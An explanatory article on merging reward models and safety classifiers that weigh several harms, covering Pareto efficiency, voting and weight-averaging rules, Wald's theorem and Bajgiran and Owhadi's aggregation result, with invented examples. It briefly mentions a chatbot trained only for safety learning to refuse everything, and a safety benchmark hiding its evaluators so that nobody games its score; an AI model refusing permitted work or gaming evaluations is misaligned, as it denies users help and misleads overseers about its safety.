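# Combining reward models and safety classifiers that weigh several kinds of harm

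## What is being combined, and what does Pareto efficiency mean here?

Companies that run AI chatbots use other models to grade the chatbots' replies. Reward models give each reply a number, and safety classifiers judge whether it is harmful. Developers often run several graders and merge their outputs into one score or verdict. The merged result should at least be Pareto efficient, a term from economics meaning that no available alternative is better in one respect and no worse in all the others.

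Take an invented case. A user writes that her brother has lost his savings to a caller posing as his bank, and that he has been talking about suicide. She wants to know how the trick worked and what to say to him. The chatbot has drafted three replies. The full reply walks through the scam, caller's script included, and adds advice on talking to the brother. The guarded reply describes the scam's warning signs and gives a crisis line. The last draft is a refusal. Three models grade the drafts for help with self-harm, help with fraud and needless refusal, but they weigh these differently, and higher scores are better:

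| Draft | Model weighted towards self-harm | Model weighted towards fraud | Model weighted towards needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Guarded reply | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Refusal | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If the developer adds up the scores, the guarded reply wins with 20 points, against 14 for the refusal and 13 for the full reply. If each model's top draft gets one vote, the refusal wins two to one. The same scores produce different winners because the aggregation rule differs. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the outputs of the combined models, called members, into one output.

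### Reward models

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt, with higher scores meaning better responses according to its training data. Those data are mostly comparisons. Someone sees a prompt with two responses and picks one, and the developer stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Comparisons are useful because they are often easier and more reliable than scoring each response directly, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

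To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response a has a hidden reward r(a), and that the chance of a beating b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. The chance for the higher-scoring response rises to 73% with a lead of 1, 88% with a lead of 2, and 95% with a lead of 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly account for most of the correction. *Characterizing,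 Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls minimizing this penalty the default objective for reward modelling from pairwise data. The reward model is usually a converted language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change its result. A 7 from one reward model therefore may not mean the same thing as a 7 from another, which is a problem when adding their scores.

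Comparisons also don't record the reason for the choice. An annotator who picks the guarded reply over the full one may have been thinking of the fraud, the brother, or neither. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reasonable annotators can disagree, and that some favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one even when it is wrong. So a reward model usually ends up with trade-off weights (how much it counts each concern against the others) that nobody wrote down.

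### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier judges whether a prompt or response is harmful, but classifiers report that judgment in different forms. Meta's Llama Guard 3 outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, without a score, according to Mozilla.ai's reference page *Llama Guard*. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* describes an output with one overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. In its worked example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only the violence category is flagged. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a middle verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. An operator can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

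*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA classifier with 24 harm categories. They include suicide and self-harm (S6), fraud and deception (S16), violence, malware, privacy, copyright and a catch-all labelled "Needs Caution". The categories overlap, so the scam script in the full reply could fall under fraud and deception, illegal activity (S22) or economic harm (S24), which includes financial fraud.

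Other lists divide harms differently. OpenAI has three categories for self-harm but none named for fraud. The nearest is "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. The safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), puts fraud under nonviolent crimes, along with theft, drug offences and hacking. The lists also differ in what they classify. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 taxonomies and found that 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation, while 30 were too loosely defined to code. A developer who wants to know how much fraud a combination misses can therefore seldom find out by checking one category for each member, and has to define fraud first and then measure it.

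### Why combine them at all

One reason is that classifiers are often specialised. OpenAI offers approved organisations a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, separate from its general one. Singh and colleagues observe that existing classifiers tend to be strong in one or two areas, such as images, many languages or custom policies, while a deployed product often needs several at once.

Classifiers also differ in the policies they are built on. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured Llama Guard's agreement with two other classifiers using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, roughly half the agreement between those two. Llama Guard's categories derive from Meta's usage policy and put much weight on privacy and intellectual property, while the other two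 classifiers' categories come from academic taxonomies. A kappa of 0.3 can come from differences in policy as well as from mistakes, so low agreement does not show that any of the classifiers is wrong. A company that answers to more than one policy may want to combine classifiers built on different ones.

Evaluators also make mistakes. The MLCommons benchmark grades chatbots with several evaluator models that work together "like a jury", as Ghosh and colleagues put it, because a single off-the-shelf evaluator might favour systems from its own developer. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further, and others are general language models given suitable instructions. MLCommons keeps the exact line-up secret so that nobody can filter a chatbot's answers through the same models and get a perfect score for a chatbot that isn't perfectly safe.

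A second model can also balance the safety reward during training. The Qwen Team worried that a chatbot rewarded only for safety might learn to refuse everything. They therefore used a separate reward model's helpfulness score, capped at −10 if Qwen3Guard judged the response unsafe and at −5 if the response was a refusal.

### Dominance and Pareto efficiency

A criterion is a single quantity to keep low or high. For classifiers, the natural criteria are error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful items of a given type that the classifier fails to flag, and the false-flag rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both depend heavily on the test items, so comparing options only makes sense on the same items. Singh and colleagues report that their classifier caught 56% of the harmful prompts in one multilingual test set, XSafety, and 94% in another, Aya Red Teaming, so its miss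 rates were 44% and 6%. Mozilla.ai's page lists false-flag rates for Llama Guard of 2.8% on one benchmark and 12.6% on another.

Suppose a developer has five classifiers to choose from and has tested all of them on one set of items, with these (again invented) results:

| Option | Missed self-harm | Missed fraud | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 6% |
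| C | 4% | 12% | 9% |
| D | 11% | 13% | 8% |
| E (flags everything) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) gives this as the standard definition and mentions false positives and false negatives as a typical pair of competing goals. Option A dominates option C because they miss the same amounts of harmful content and A flags less harmless content. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A misses less self-harm content and B misses less fraud.

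An option is Pareto efficient if no available option dominates it. A, B and E are Pareto efficient. An option is weakly Pareto efficient if no available option is strictly better on every criterion. C meets this weaker condition because A only ties with it on the two miss rates and no other option beats it on all three criteria. D does not meet it, because A and B both beat it on every criterion.

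E belongs among the efficient options because it flags everything and so misses nothing, which no other option can match on the first two columns. Efficiency only rules out an option if another is at least as good on every column and better on at least one, so an efficient option can still make a bad trade-off. Efficiency also depends on which options are available. If A were removed from the table, C would become efficient without any change to C itself.

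Depending on the problem, an option can be a single reply, as in the opening case, or a classifier with its threshold (the score above which it flags). It can also be a policy, which is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

### Efficiency is not unanimity

"Pareto optimality" often refers to a different requirement, unanimity, which means that if every member ranks one option above another, so does the combination. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) use the term this way in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, following social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) does the same. Emmerich and Deutz use it for results that no available alternative dominates. Readers of papers on reward models therefore need to check which meaning is intended.

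A combination can make a choice that is Pareto efficient on the criteria and still break unanimity among its members. Suppose every member adds up the three error rates in the table. All of them then rank A, with a total of 22, far above E, with 100. A combination that puts E first breaks unanimity, even though E is Pareto efficient on the criteria. A combination can also respect unanimity and make a dominated choice. Suppose a new kind of scam appears in no member's training data, and every member scores a reply containing the scam script above an otherwise identical reply without it. A combination that respects unanimity must repeat the error and prefer the reply with the script, which is dominated on the criteria.

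Unanimity is about the members' rankings, while efficiency is about the criteria themselves. If every member measures the criteria correctly and ranks options by a weighted sum with a positive weight on each criterion, all members rank a dominating option above the one it dominates, so a combined ranking that respects unanimity also respects efficiency. In the opening case, unanimity places no constraint on the combined ranking because the three models don't all agree on any pair of drafts.

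### What a developer can combine

Members that are each Pareto efficient can still combine into something that is not, and whether they do depends on what the developer merges. "Combining models" covers at least five operations:

- Scores. The developer adds the members' numbers, multiplies them or takes the lowest. The commonest version is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results.
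- Verdicts. Each member passes or blocks, and the developer takes a majority or blocks whatever any single member flags. With a pass mark of 5 in the opening case, a majority lets through both the guarded reply and the refusal, while the any-flag rule leaves only the guarded reply.
- Trade-off weights. Here the developer settles how much self-harm, fraud and false flags should count, perhaps by averaging several parties' weights, and only then builds one classifier to suit. That can give a different classifier from building one per party and merging their verdicts afterwards.
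- Model parameters, the numbers inside a model that training sets. A developer can average two models of the same design, parameter by parameter, into a third. If the reward is just a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, as in the setting that Ge and colleagues study, the new model's score is exactly the average of the old scores. In a neural network with many layers there is no such guarantee.
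- Rankings. Ge and colleagues treat each person as a voter with a hidden set of weights on the features of a response. They look for rules that turn everyone's rankings into a single ranking that one set of weights could have produced. Rankings drop the size of the gaps, so the 0 that one model gave the refusal counts for no more than a narrow last place would.

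## When does a combination of Pareto-efficient models stay Pareto efficient?

Two safety classifiers can each be Pareto efficient and still combine into one that isn't. An invented example with five groups of messages shows how. Suppose the classifiers can sort messages into these groups but can't tell apart the messages within a group:

| Group | Share of all self-harm content | Share of all fraud content | Share of all harmless content |
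|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hints of self-harm | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| 2. Hints of fraud | 0% | 40% | 3% |
| 3. Vaguely worrying | 30% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 4. Blatant | 30% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 5. Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Each column adds up to 100%. Classifiers differ only in how often they flag each group, from never to always. Flagging group 1 catches 40% of the self-harm content and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless content.

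Classifier 1 flags groups 1 and 4. It misses 30% of the self-harm content (group 3) and 70% of the fraud (groups 2 and 3), and it flags 3.5% of the harmless content. Classifier 2 flags groups 2 and 4, so it misses 70% of the self-harm content and 30% of the fraud. It also flags 3.5% of the harmless content.

To check that Classifier 1 is efficient, put a cost on each kind of error: 1 for each percentage point of missed self-harm content, 0.05 for each point of missed fraud, and 10 for each point of harmless content flagged. (False flags get the big number because harmless messages usually far outnumber harmful ones, so one point is a lot of messages.) Flagging a group pays if the harm it catches outweighs the false flags:

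| Group | Weighted harm caught | Weighted false flags | Worth flagging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | No |
| 3 | 31.5 | 35 | No |
| 4 | 31.5 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 900 | No |

Flagging groups 1 and 4, as Classifier 1 does, gives a lower weighted loss than any other choice. Since all the weights are positive, an option that dominated Classifier 1 would have a lower weighted loss still, so no option dominates it. The same argument works for Classifier 2 with weights of 0.05, 1 and 10.

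### Mixing the verdicts

Suppose the developer tosses a coin to choose which of the two handles each message. The error rates are then the averages of the two, so this misses 50% of self-harm content and 50% of fraud, and flags 3.5% of harmless content. The developer could do better by always flagging group 4 and flagging group 3 two-thirds of the time. That misses the 40% of self-harm content in group 1 and a third of the 30% in group 3, which is still 50% in total. The total for fraud is also 50%, with group 2 in place of group 1. But it flags only 2.83% of harmless content, which is the 0.5% in group 4 plus two-thirds of the 3.5% in group 3.

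Blocking whatever either classifier flags has the same problem. This rule flags groups 1, 2 and 4, so it misses 30% of each harm and flags 6.5% of harmless content. Always flagging groups 3 and 4, and flagging groups 1 and 2 three times in ten, is better on all three criteria:

| Rule | Missed self-harm | Missed fraud | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the classifiers | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
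| Group 4 always, group 3 two times in three | 50% | 50% | 2.83% |
| Flag whatever either classifier flags | 30% | 30% | 6.5% |
| Groups 3 and 4 always, 1 and 2 three times in ten | 28% | 28% | 5.8% |

The problem is group 3. Each group can be scored by how much weighted harm flagging it catches per point of false flags. With Classifier 1's weights, group 4 scores 63, group 1 scores 13.3 and group 3 scores 9, while the others score far lower. Classifier 2's weights give the same scores with group 2 in place of group 1. Both classifiers have a cutoff of 10, so group 3 narrowly misses both. Yet for someone who cares equally about both harms, flagging group 3 is better than flagging groups 1 and 2. It catches 8.6 points of self-harm content and 8.6 points of fraud per point of false flags, compared with 6.7 of each when the false flags are split evenly between groups 1 and 2. Voting can't add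 group 3 because neither classifier flags it.

The better rules flag some groups only part of the time. They have to, because no rule that flags either all or none of each group dominates the either-flags rule. Partial flagging doesn't need real randomness. A fixed arbitrary split of the messages, such as by checksum, gives the same rates and always treats the same message the same way.

The better rules also need access to the messages. A developer who has only the two verdicts can't tell group 3 from group 5, since neither classifier flags either group, so catching group 3 would also mean flagging 93.5% of all harmless content. The coin toss and the either-flags rule are both efficient when the developer has only the verdicts, and become inefficient once the developer can sort the messages again.

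### Averaging the weights

Instead of mixing verdicts, the developer can average the two sets of weights and build a new classifier that minimizes the weighted sum of errors. The averaged weights are 0.525 for each harm and 10 for false flags. A group is worth flagging only if the weighted harm caught exceeds the weighted false flags. These are 21 and 30 for each of groups 1 and 2, 31.5 and 35 for group 3, and 31.5 and 5 for group 4, so the new classifier flags only group 4. It is Pareto efficient because it minimizes a weighted sum in which every weight is positive, but it misses 70% of the self-harm content and 70% of the fraud, and it flags 0.5% of harmless content.

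With weights of 1, 1 and 10 instead, groups 1 to 4 are all worth flagging. The resulting classifier catches every harmful message but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It is Pareto efficient too, so efficiency alone can't determine which trade-off is right. A crisis service might want this classifier, while a company selling a word processor might find it unacceptable to flag one in ten harmless messages.

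An efficient rule can be a worse choice than an inefficient one. For a developer whose own weights are 1, 1 and 10, the either-flags rule has a weighted loss of 125 and the classifier built on averaged weights has a weighted loss of 145, so this developer should prefer the inefficient either-flags rule if those are the only two options. In *Statistical Decision Theory*, Rougier (2015) makes the general point that an efficient statistical procedure need not dominate a given inefficient one. Someone criticized for using an inefficient rule can fairly reply that nobody has yet identified a rule that dominates it.

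Averaging the weights did improve the ranking in the example by moving group 3 up to second place, with a score of 9 against 7 for groups 1 and 2. If the developer also lowers the penalty for false flags from 10 to 8, the classifier flags group 3 too, and the miss rates fall to 40% each, with 4% false flags. At any penalty below 7, it also flags groups 1 and 2. The averaged classifier misses so much because both of its members penalize false flags heavily, and so does their average.

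### Why a single harm type causes no trouble

Voting can't cause this kind of inefficiency when only one type of harm is weighed against false flags, provided the members are efficient and use the same information. Without the fraud column, each group in the example has a likelihood ratio, which is its share of the harmful content divided by its share of the harmless content. The ratio is 60 for group 4, 13.3 for group 1, 8.6 for group 3 and zero for the other two. An efficient classifier has to flag the groups in that order. If it flagged group 3 while passing group 1, it could shift some of its flags from group 3 to group 1 and catch more harm with the same number of false flags.

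The general version is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. In the form given by the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the predictor that catches the most positives under a cap on false positives is always a likelihood-ratio test, which flags every item whose ratio is above some threshold. Efficient classifiers that use the same information therefore differ only in their thresholds, so the sets of items they flag are nested. Here the sets are group 4 alone, then groups 4 and 1, then groups 4, 1 and 3.

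When the sets of items flagged by Pareto-efficient classifiers are nested, a vote flags the same set as one of the classifiers, so the combination is also Pareto efficient. Flagging whatever any classifier flags gives the largest set, requiring all of them to agree gives the smallest, and a majority vote of three gives the middle one.

Choosing between two Pareto-efficient classifiers by coin toss can still give an inefficient result. The classifier that flags only group 4 misses 70% of harmful content and flags 0.5% of harmless content. The one that flags groups 1, 3 and 4 misses nothing and flags 7% of harmless content. Tossing a coin between them misses 35% and flags 3.75% of harmless content. Flagging group 4 always and group 1 seven times in eight also misses 35%, but flags only 3.125% of harmless content. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) explains why. The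 ROC curve plots the share of harm caught against the false-flag rate, and the best achievable curve is concave. A coin toss between two classifiers on that curve gives a point on the straight line between them, which never passes above the curve and usually runs below it.

The assumption about shared information is strong. One classifier may read only the prompt while another also reads the reply, and two trained models make different mistakes even on identical input. The sets of items they flag then overlap, but neither set contains the other. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar, 2007) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the best rule for combining several yes-or-no classifiers. One can apply the lemma to the pattern of verdicts, so that "both flag" and "only the prompt classifier flags" each have their own likelihood ratio.

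With two types of harm, each item has a likelihood ratio for each type. Efficient classifiers no longer have to rank items in the same order, so the sets they flag needn't be nested.

### The weights behind every efficient rule

The example used positive weights to show that a classifier was efficient. The statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that, under suitable conditions, every efficient rule has the lowest weighted total loss for some set of weights.

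In Wald's setting, statistical decision theory, the world is in one of several states, a decision-maker sees data that depend on the state, and a decision rule turns the data into an action. The risk of a rule in a given state is its average loss when that state is the true one. Statisticians call a rule admissible if it is Pareto efficient when the risk in each state is a separate criterion. In a standard example from *Statistical Inference* (Shaw, 2019), the sample median has about 1.57 times the risk of the sample mean as an estimate of the centre of a bell curve, wherever the true centre lies, so the mean dominates the median.

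The five-group example fits this setting exactly. The state is whether a message is self-harm content, fraud or harmless, and the data are the group it falls in. The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the miss rate in each of the two harmful states and the false-flag rate in the harmless state.

A prior assigns a probability to each state, and a Bayes rule minimises the risk averaged with those probabilities. The prior is therefore a set of trade-off weights scaled to add up to 1. Classifier 1's weights of 1, 0.05 and 10 become a prior of about 9% self-harm, 0.5% fraud and 90.5% harmless. These percentages don't have to match the actual proportions of messages, because they can reflect how bad the errors are as well as how common the messages are.

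Rougier states Wald's complete class theorem for finitely many actions and states. A rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

The "if" half is the argument already used for Classifier 1: a dominating rule would have a lower weighted total. The "only if" half needs some geometry:

1. Plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks, here the three error rates. Call the set of all achievable points the risk set.
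2. The risk set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This is because the decision-maker can toss a weighted coin between two rules, and the risks of the mixture are the weighted averages. Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, prove the same for classifiers and their confusion matrices, the tables that count each combination of true and predicted class.
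3. Take an efficient point r, and consider every conceivable point that is at least as good as r on all criteria. These points form a corner-shaped region with r at its tip. Since nothing achievable dominates r, the region and the risk set touch only at r.
4. Both sets are convex, so a flat surface fits between them, passing through r. This is the separating hyperplane theorem.
5. The equation of that surface says that some weighted sum of the risks equals a constant. No weight can be negative. If one were, lowering that risk would raise the weighted sum, and a point in the corner-shaped region would land on the wrong side.
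6. The whole risk set lies on the other side, so no achievable rule has a lower weighted sum than r.

The surface has to be chosen carefully. For example, the classifier that flags groups 1 to 4 misses nothing, so a surface with all its weight on missed self-harm content touches the risk set there, but it puts zero weight on the other two errors. When the number of rules is finite (before any mixing), the risk set has flat faces and sharp corners, and one can always tilt the surface until every weight is positive while it still touches the set at the same point.

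The theorem shows what is wrong with the either-flags rule. Suppose some weights gave this rule the lowest weighted sum of errors. To justify flagging group 1, 40 times the self-harm weight must be at least 3 times the false-flag weight, and the same holds for fraud and group 2. Together, the two harm weights must then be at least 0.15 times the false-flag weight. With those weights, flagging group 3 catches harm weighted at least 4.5 times the false-flag weight and adds false flags weighted only 3.5 times that weight. So any weights that justify flagging groups 1 and 2 also require flagging group 3, which the either-flags rule doesn't flag.

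Mixing can also improve on an option that no single alternative dominates. *Complete Class*, a 2018 essay by Abram Demski, gives an example with two possible worlds, where higher numbers are better. One action is worth 2 in both worlds, another is worth 1 and 10, and a third is worth 10 and 1. Neither of the other actions dominates the first, but it isn't the best choice under any prior. A coin toss between the other two is worth 5.5 on average in each world, which beats the first action in both. The coin toss helps because the line between the second and third actions runs along the edge of the achievable set, whereas the line between Classifiers 1 and 2 runs through the inside of theirs.

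### Bajgiran and Owhadi's four steps

In *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) use an idea suggested by Wald's theorem to work out how to combine a finite set of efficient models into one that is also efficient. They note that a weighted average of the models themselves isn't generally efficient. Their examples are statistical estimates and a financial planner listening to several experts. They don't discuss reward models or safety classifiers, so applying their work to types of harm goes beyond what they claim.

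Their argument has four steps:

1. A sensible way of combining models should always return an efficient model.
2. By the complete class theorem, every efficient model minimises average risk under some prior, so one can combine the models by combining their priors.
3. A prior is also a ranking. It ranks one model above another if the first has the lower average risk under that prior.
4. The combination should respect agreement. If the combined ranking of one set of members and the combined ranking of a separate set both put model x above model y, the combined ranking of everyone should too.

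The argument needs both step 1, which is Pareto efficiency, and step 4, which is a form of unanimity. Efficiency alone would let the developer ignore the members and always use some favourite prior. Step 4 rules that out, and it constrains the combination in the five-group example. Under either classifier's weights, the total loss is 78.5 for flagging only group 4 and 100 for flagging groups 1 to 4. Both classifiers therefore rank missing 70% of the harm as better than flagging 10% of the harmless messages, so a combination that respects their agreement must rank them the same way.

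From these steps Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi derive the form that a combination must take. Each member e gets a fixed positive weight w(e). For a set A of members with priors π(e), the combined prior is

π(A) = Σ w(e) π(e) / Σ w(e), with both sums over the members in A,

and the combined model is one that minimises the average risk under π(A). A fixed weight means that a member's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the set. If three members have weights 2, 1 and 1, the first two on their own get shares of two-thirds and one-third. When the third joins, the shares become a half, a quarter and a quarter, and the ratio between the first two is still 2 to 1.

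The condition in step 4 has a weaker and a stronger version. The stronger version adds that if one set of members strictly prefers x and the other is indifferent, the combination must strictly prefer x. Under the weaker version, the developer may also sort the members into ranks and average only those in the highest rank present. For example, a company could rank classifiers built on its legal obligations above all others, so the others would count only when no legal classifier was available.

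The proof that the combined prior is an average of the members' priors uses the same kind of geometry as Wald's theorem. If the combined prior were not such an average, there would be two models that the members all rank one way and the combination ranks the other way. Showing that the weights are fixed takes a further argument. With three members x, y and z, the joint prior must lie on the line from x's prior to the joint prior of y and z, and also on the line from z's prior to the joint prior of x and y. Two different lines cross at only one point, so the joint priors of the pairs determine the joint prior of all three, and the weights must be consistent across every set of members.

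In the five-group example, changing the member weights can produce only three outcomes. If either classifier gets more than about 74% of the total weight, the combination is identical to that classifier. Otherwise, it flags only group 4. No member weights lead to flagging group 3, because flagging it isn't worthwhile under either classifier's weighting of the harms. A developer who wants group 3 flagged has to find other classifiers or change how these two weigh the harms.

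### From averaged weights to a working classifier

A voting rule leaves out the last step of the recipe, which is to minimise the average risk under the combined prior. The developer has to optimise again after averaging, and mixing the old outputs doesn't do the same thing. Adding up reward scores and picking the reply with the highest total is closer to averaging weights than to voting, because the choice comes after the averaging.

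Optimising again means making one small decision per message, rather than searching through every possible classifier. The rule with the lowest expected loss overall picks, for each observation, the action with the lowest expected loss given that observation, a reduction Rougier calls "astounding". This requires only a model that estimates how likely a message is to be self-harm content, fraud or harmless. Narasimhan and colleagues build classifiers this way by adjusting the output of an existing probability model, so new weights don't require training a new model.

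The weights in the five-group example apply to error rates, so they have to be converted into costs per error before a classifier can use them on individual messages. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) does this by dividing each weight by its class's share of the data. Suppose 1% of messages are self-harm content, 1% are fraud and 98% are harmless. Rate weights of 1, 1 and 10 then become costs of 100, 100 and about 10.2 per message. If the model gives a message a 5% chance of being self-harm content and a 3% chance of being fraud, passing it has an expected cost of 8 and flagging it about 9.4, so the classifier passes it. If the self-harm probability rises to 7%, the expected costs become 10 and about 9.2, and the classifier flags it. If the classifier also has to name the category, Tian and Feng show that the best answer is the class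 with the highest cost times probability. These decisions are only optimal if the probabilities are accurate. If the model overstates the chance of fraud, the rule is optimal for data with more fraud than there really is.

Many developers would struggle to decide how much weight to give a missed fraud message, but may find it easier to agree on limits for error rates. Tian and Feng study a method in which the developer caps some error rates and minimises a weighted sum of the errors. In the five-group example, suppose the developer wants to miss no more than 30% of either harm, with as few false flags as possible. The best rule always flags groups 3 and 4, and flags groups 1 and 2 one time in four. It flags 5.5% of harmless content, one percentage point less than the either-flags rule at the same miss rates.

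Using limits still involves weights. Tian and Feng turn each limit into an extra weight on the error it restricts and search for the right size. In this example, the limits amount to weights of 0.75, 0.75 and 10. Some sets of limits can't be met. A classifier that misses at most 10% of each harm has to flag at least 8.5% of the harmless messages, so it can't also keep false flags to 5% or less. Given enough data, Tian and Feng's methods detect such cases. The methods keep to the limits only approximately, because they have to estimate the error rates from a sample.

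### Where the result runs out

The fixed-weight result requires that the members' priors not all lie on one line, which takes at least three members and three criteria. A companion paper, *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021), shows how the result can fail when they do. In its example, three members sit on a line at 0, ½ and 1. The first two combine to ¼ and the last two to ¾, so each of these pairs has equal weights. But the members at 0 and 1 combine to ⅜, which gives them weights in the ratio 5 to 3. Every combination is an average of its parts, as step 4 requires, yet no fixed weights fit all of them. The ranked version needs even more variety among the members. Each must have at least two others with which it truly averages, meaning that both members of the pair affect the result. Always deferring to a single top-ranked member meets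 the looser consistency condition, but the theorem for the ranked version does not cover it.

One model can also fit several priors. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi acknowledge this and assume that the modeller picks one somehow, but the choice can change the combined classifier. Classifier 1 gives the lowest loss for weights of 1, 0.05 and 10, but also for 1.15, 0.01 and 10. Classifier 2 also fits 0.4, 0.76 and 10. Averaging this second pair of weights gives 0.775, 0.385 and 10. With those weights, flagging group 1 avoids a loss of 31 and adds a loss of 30, so the combination flags groups 1 and 4 and is identical to Classifier 1. The first pair gave a classifier that flags only group 4. Both original classifiers behave the same under either pair, so the developer can't tell from their verdicts which weights to use. The problem is worst when a classifier distinguishes only a few groups, since its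 behaviour then stays the same over a wide range of weights.

Minimizing a weighted sum can also select a Pareto-inefficient model when some weights are zero. Suppose a developer puts weight 1 on each miss rate and 0 on false flags. Flagging only groups 1 to 4 and flagging every message both have a weighted total of zero, although the first dominates the second. The finite form of Wald's theorem avoids this by requiring positive weights. The more general version that Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi use, which allows infinitely many states, guarantees only that some prior exists, and that prior may contain zeros. Averaging removes a zero only if at least one member that counts toward the average gives that criterion a positive weight.

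When the list of criteria is finite, requiring every weight to be positive loses very little. Suppose the achievable combinations of two errors form a round disc. The leftmost point is efficient because no other point has so little of the first error, but it minimises the weighted sum only when the weights are 1 and 0. If the second error gets a tiny positive weight instead, the minimum moves very slightly along the edge. The Arrow–Barankin–Blackwell theorem of 1953 shows that, in a compact convex set, every efficient option can be approximated as closely as one likes by options that are optimal for strictly positive weights. *ABB theorems* (Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina, 2024) constructs a case with infinitely many criteria where this fails, but that exception doesn't affect a list of 24 harm categories.

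Step 3 ranks by a prior, which assumes that an increase in missed fraud from 0% to 10% is exactly as bad as an increase from 60% to 70%. This is a strong assumption, and Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi concede that real decision-makers may not share it.

Then there is the premise that the members are efficient in the first place, which is hard to check. Statisticians learned this the hard way. The sample mean beats the median, and for a long time it looked unbeatable. Then Charles Stein showed that when one estimates three or more such means at once and adds up the squared errors, another method dominates it. For a single observation x of d quantities, each with variance 1, the James–Stein estimator is

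(1 − (d − 2) / ‖x‖²) x,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared observations. It pulls all the estimates towards zero together, and its expected total error is lower whatever the true values are. Other estimators dominate the James–Stein estimator in turn. Rougier remarks that the standard method is still the most widely used in applied work, decades after what he calls "Stein's bombshell".

A trained safety classifier is far more complicated than a sample mean, and nobody can test it against every prior. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi suggest a partial check: choose a prior, find the model that minimises average risk under it, and measure the gap between that model's average risk and the classifier's. If there is a gap under every prior, the classifier isn't efficient and has no prior of its own to put into the average. The developer can still use the prior with the smallest gap, but the theorem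 no longer covers the result, and the paper leaves open how small the gap must be.

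## What does a weighted average guarantee, and does it matter what is averaged?

If every criterion has a positive weight, the option with the highest weighted sum is Pareto efficient, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. This is the argument already used for Classifier 1, and it means a developer who adds up scores doesn't need to check for efficiency first. It works for any set of options, whether three draft replies or every possible setting of a neural network. By the same arithmetic, a weighted sum respects unanimity, meaning that if every member scores one option above another, that option also has the higher sum.

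The proof fails if a weight is zero, as when the developer gave false flags no weight, because an option that dominates the chosen one may then only tie with it on the weighted total. The choice is still weakly efficient, meaning that no option is better on every criterion, because such an option would have a higher total.

A member that rewards something harmful can also break the guarantee, because the proof covers only the scores that go into the sum. Suppose one reward model adds 2 points for each unit of protection against fraud, while another, trained on the choices of annotators who liked detail, subtracts 1. With equal weights, each unit of protection still adds half a point. If the second model gets more than two-thirds of the weight, each unit lowers the sum, which then favours a reply with a scam script over an otherwise identical one without it. A weighted sum can therefore include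 a bad member and keep the guarantee, as long as the other members outweigh it on every criterion.

### When a weighted sum is the only choice

The economist John Harsanyi proved a kind of converse. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), the question is how to combine the preferences of several people into one ranking for society. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three assumptions about lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance with known probabilities:

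- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, meaning the average of some score over the possible outcomes.
- The overall ranking does the same with a score of its own.
- If everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the overall ranking. If someone also strictly prefers A, the overall ranking strictly prefers A.

The overall score must then be a weighted sum of the individual scores, with positive weights.

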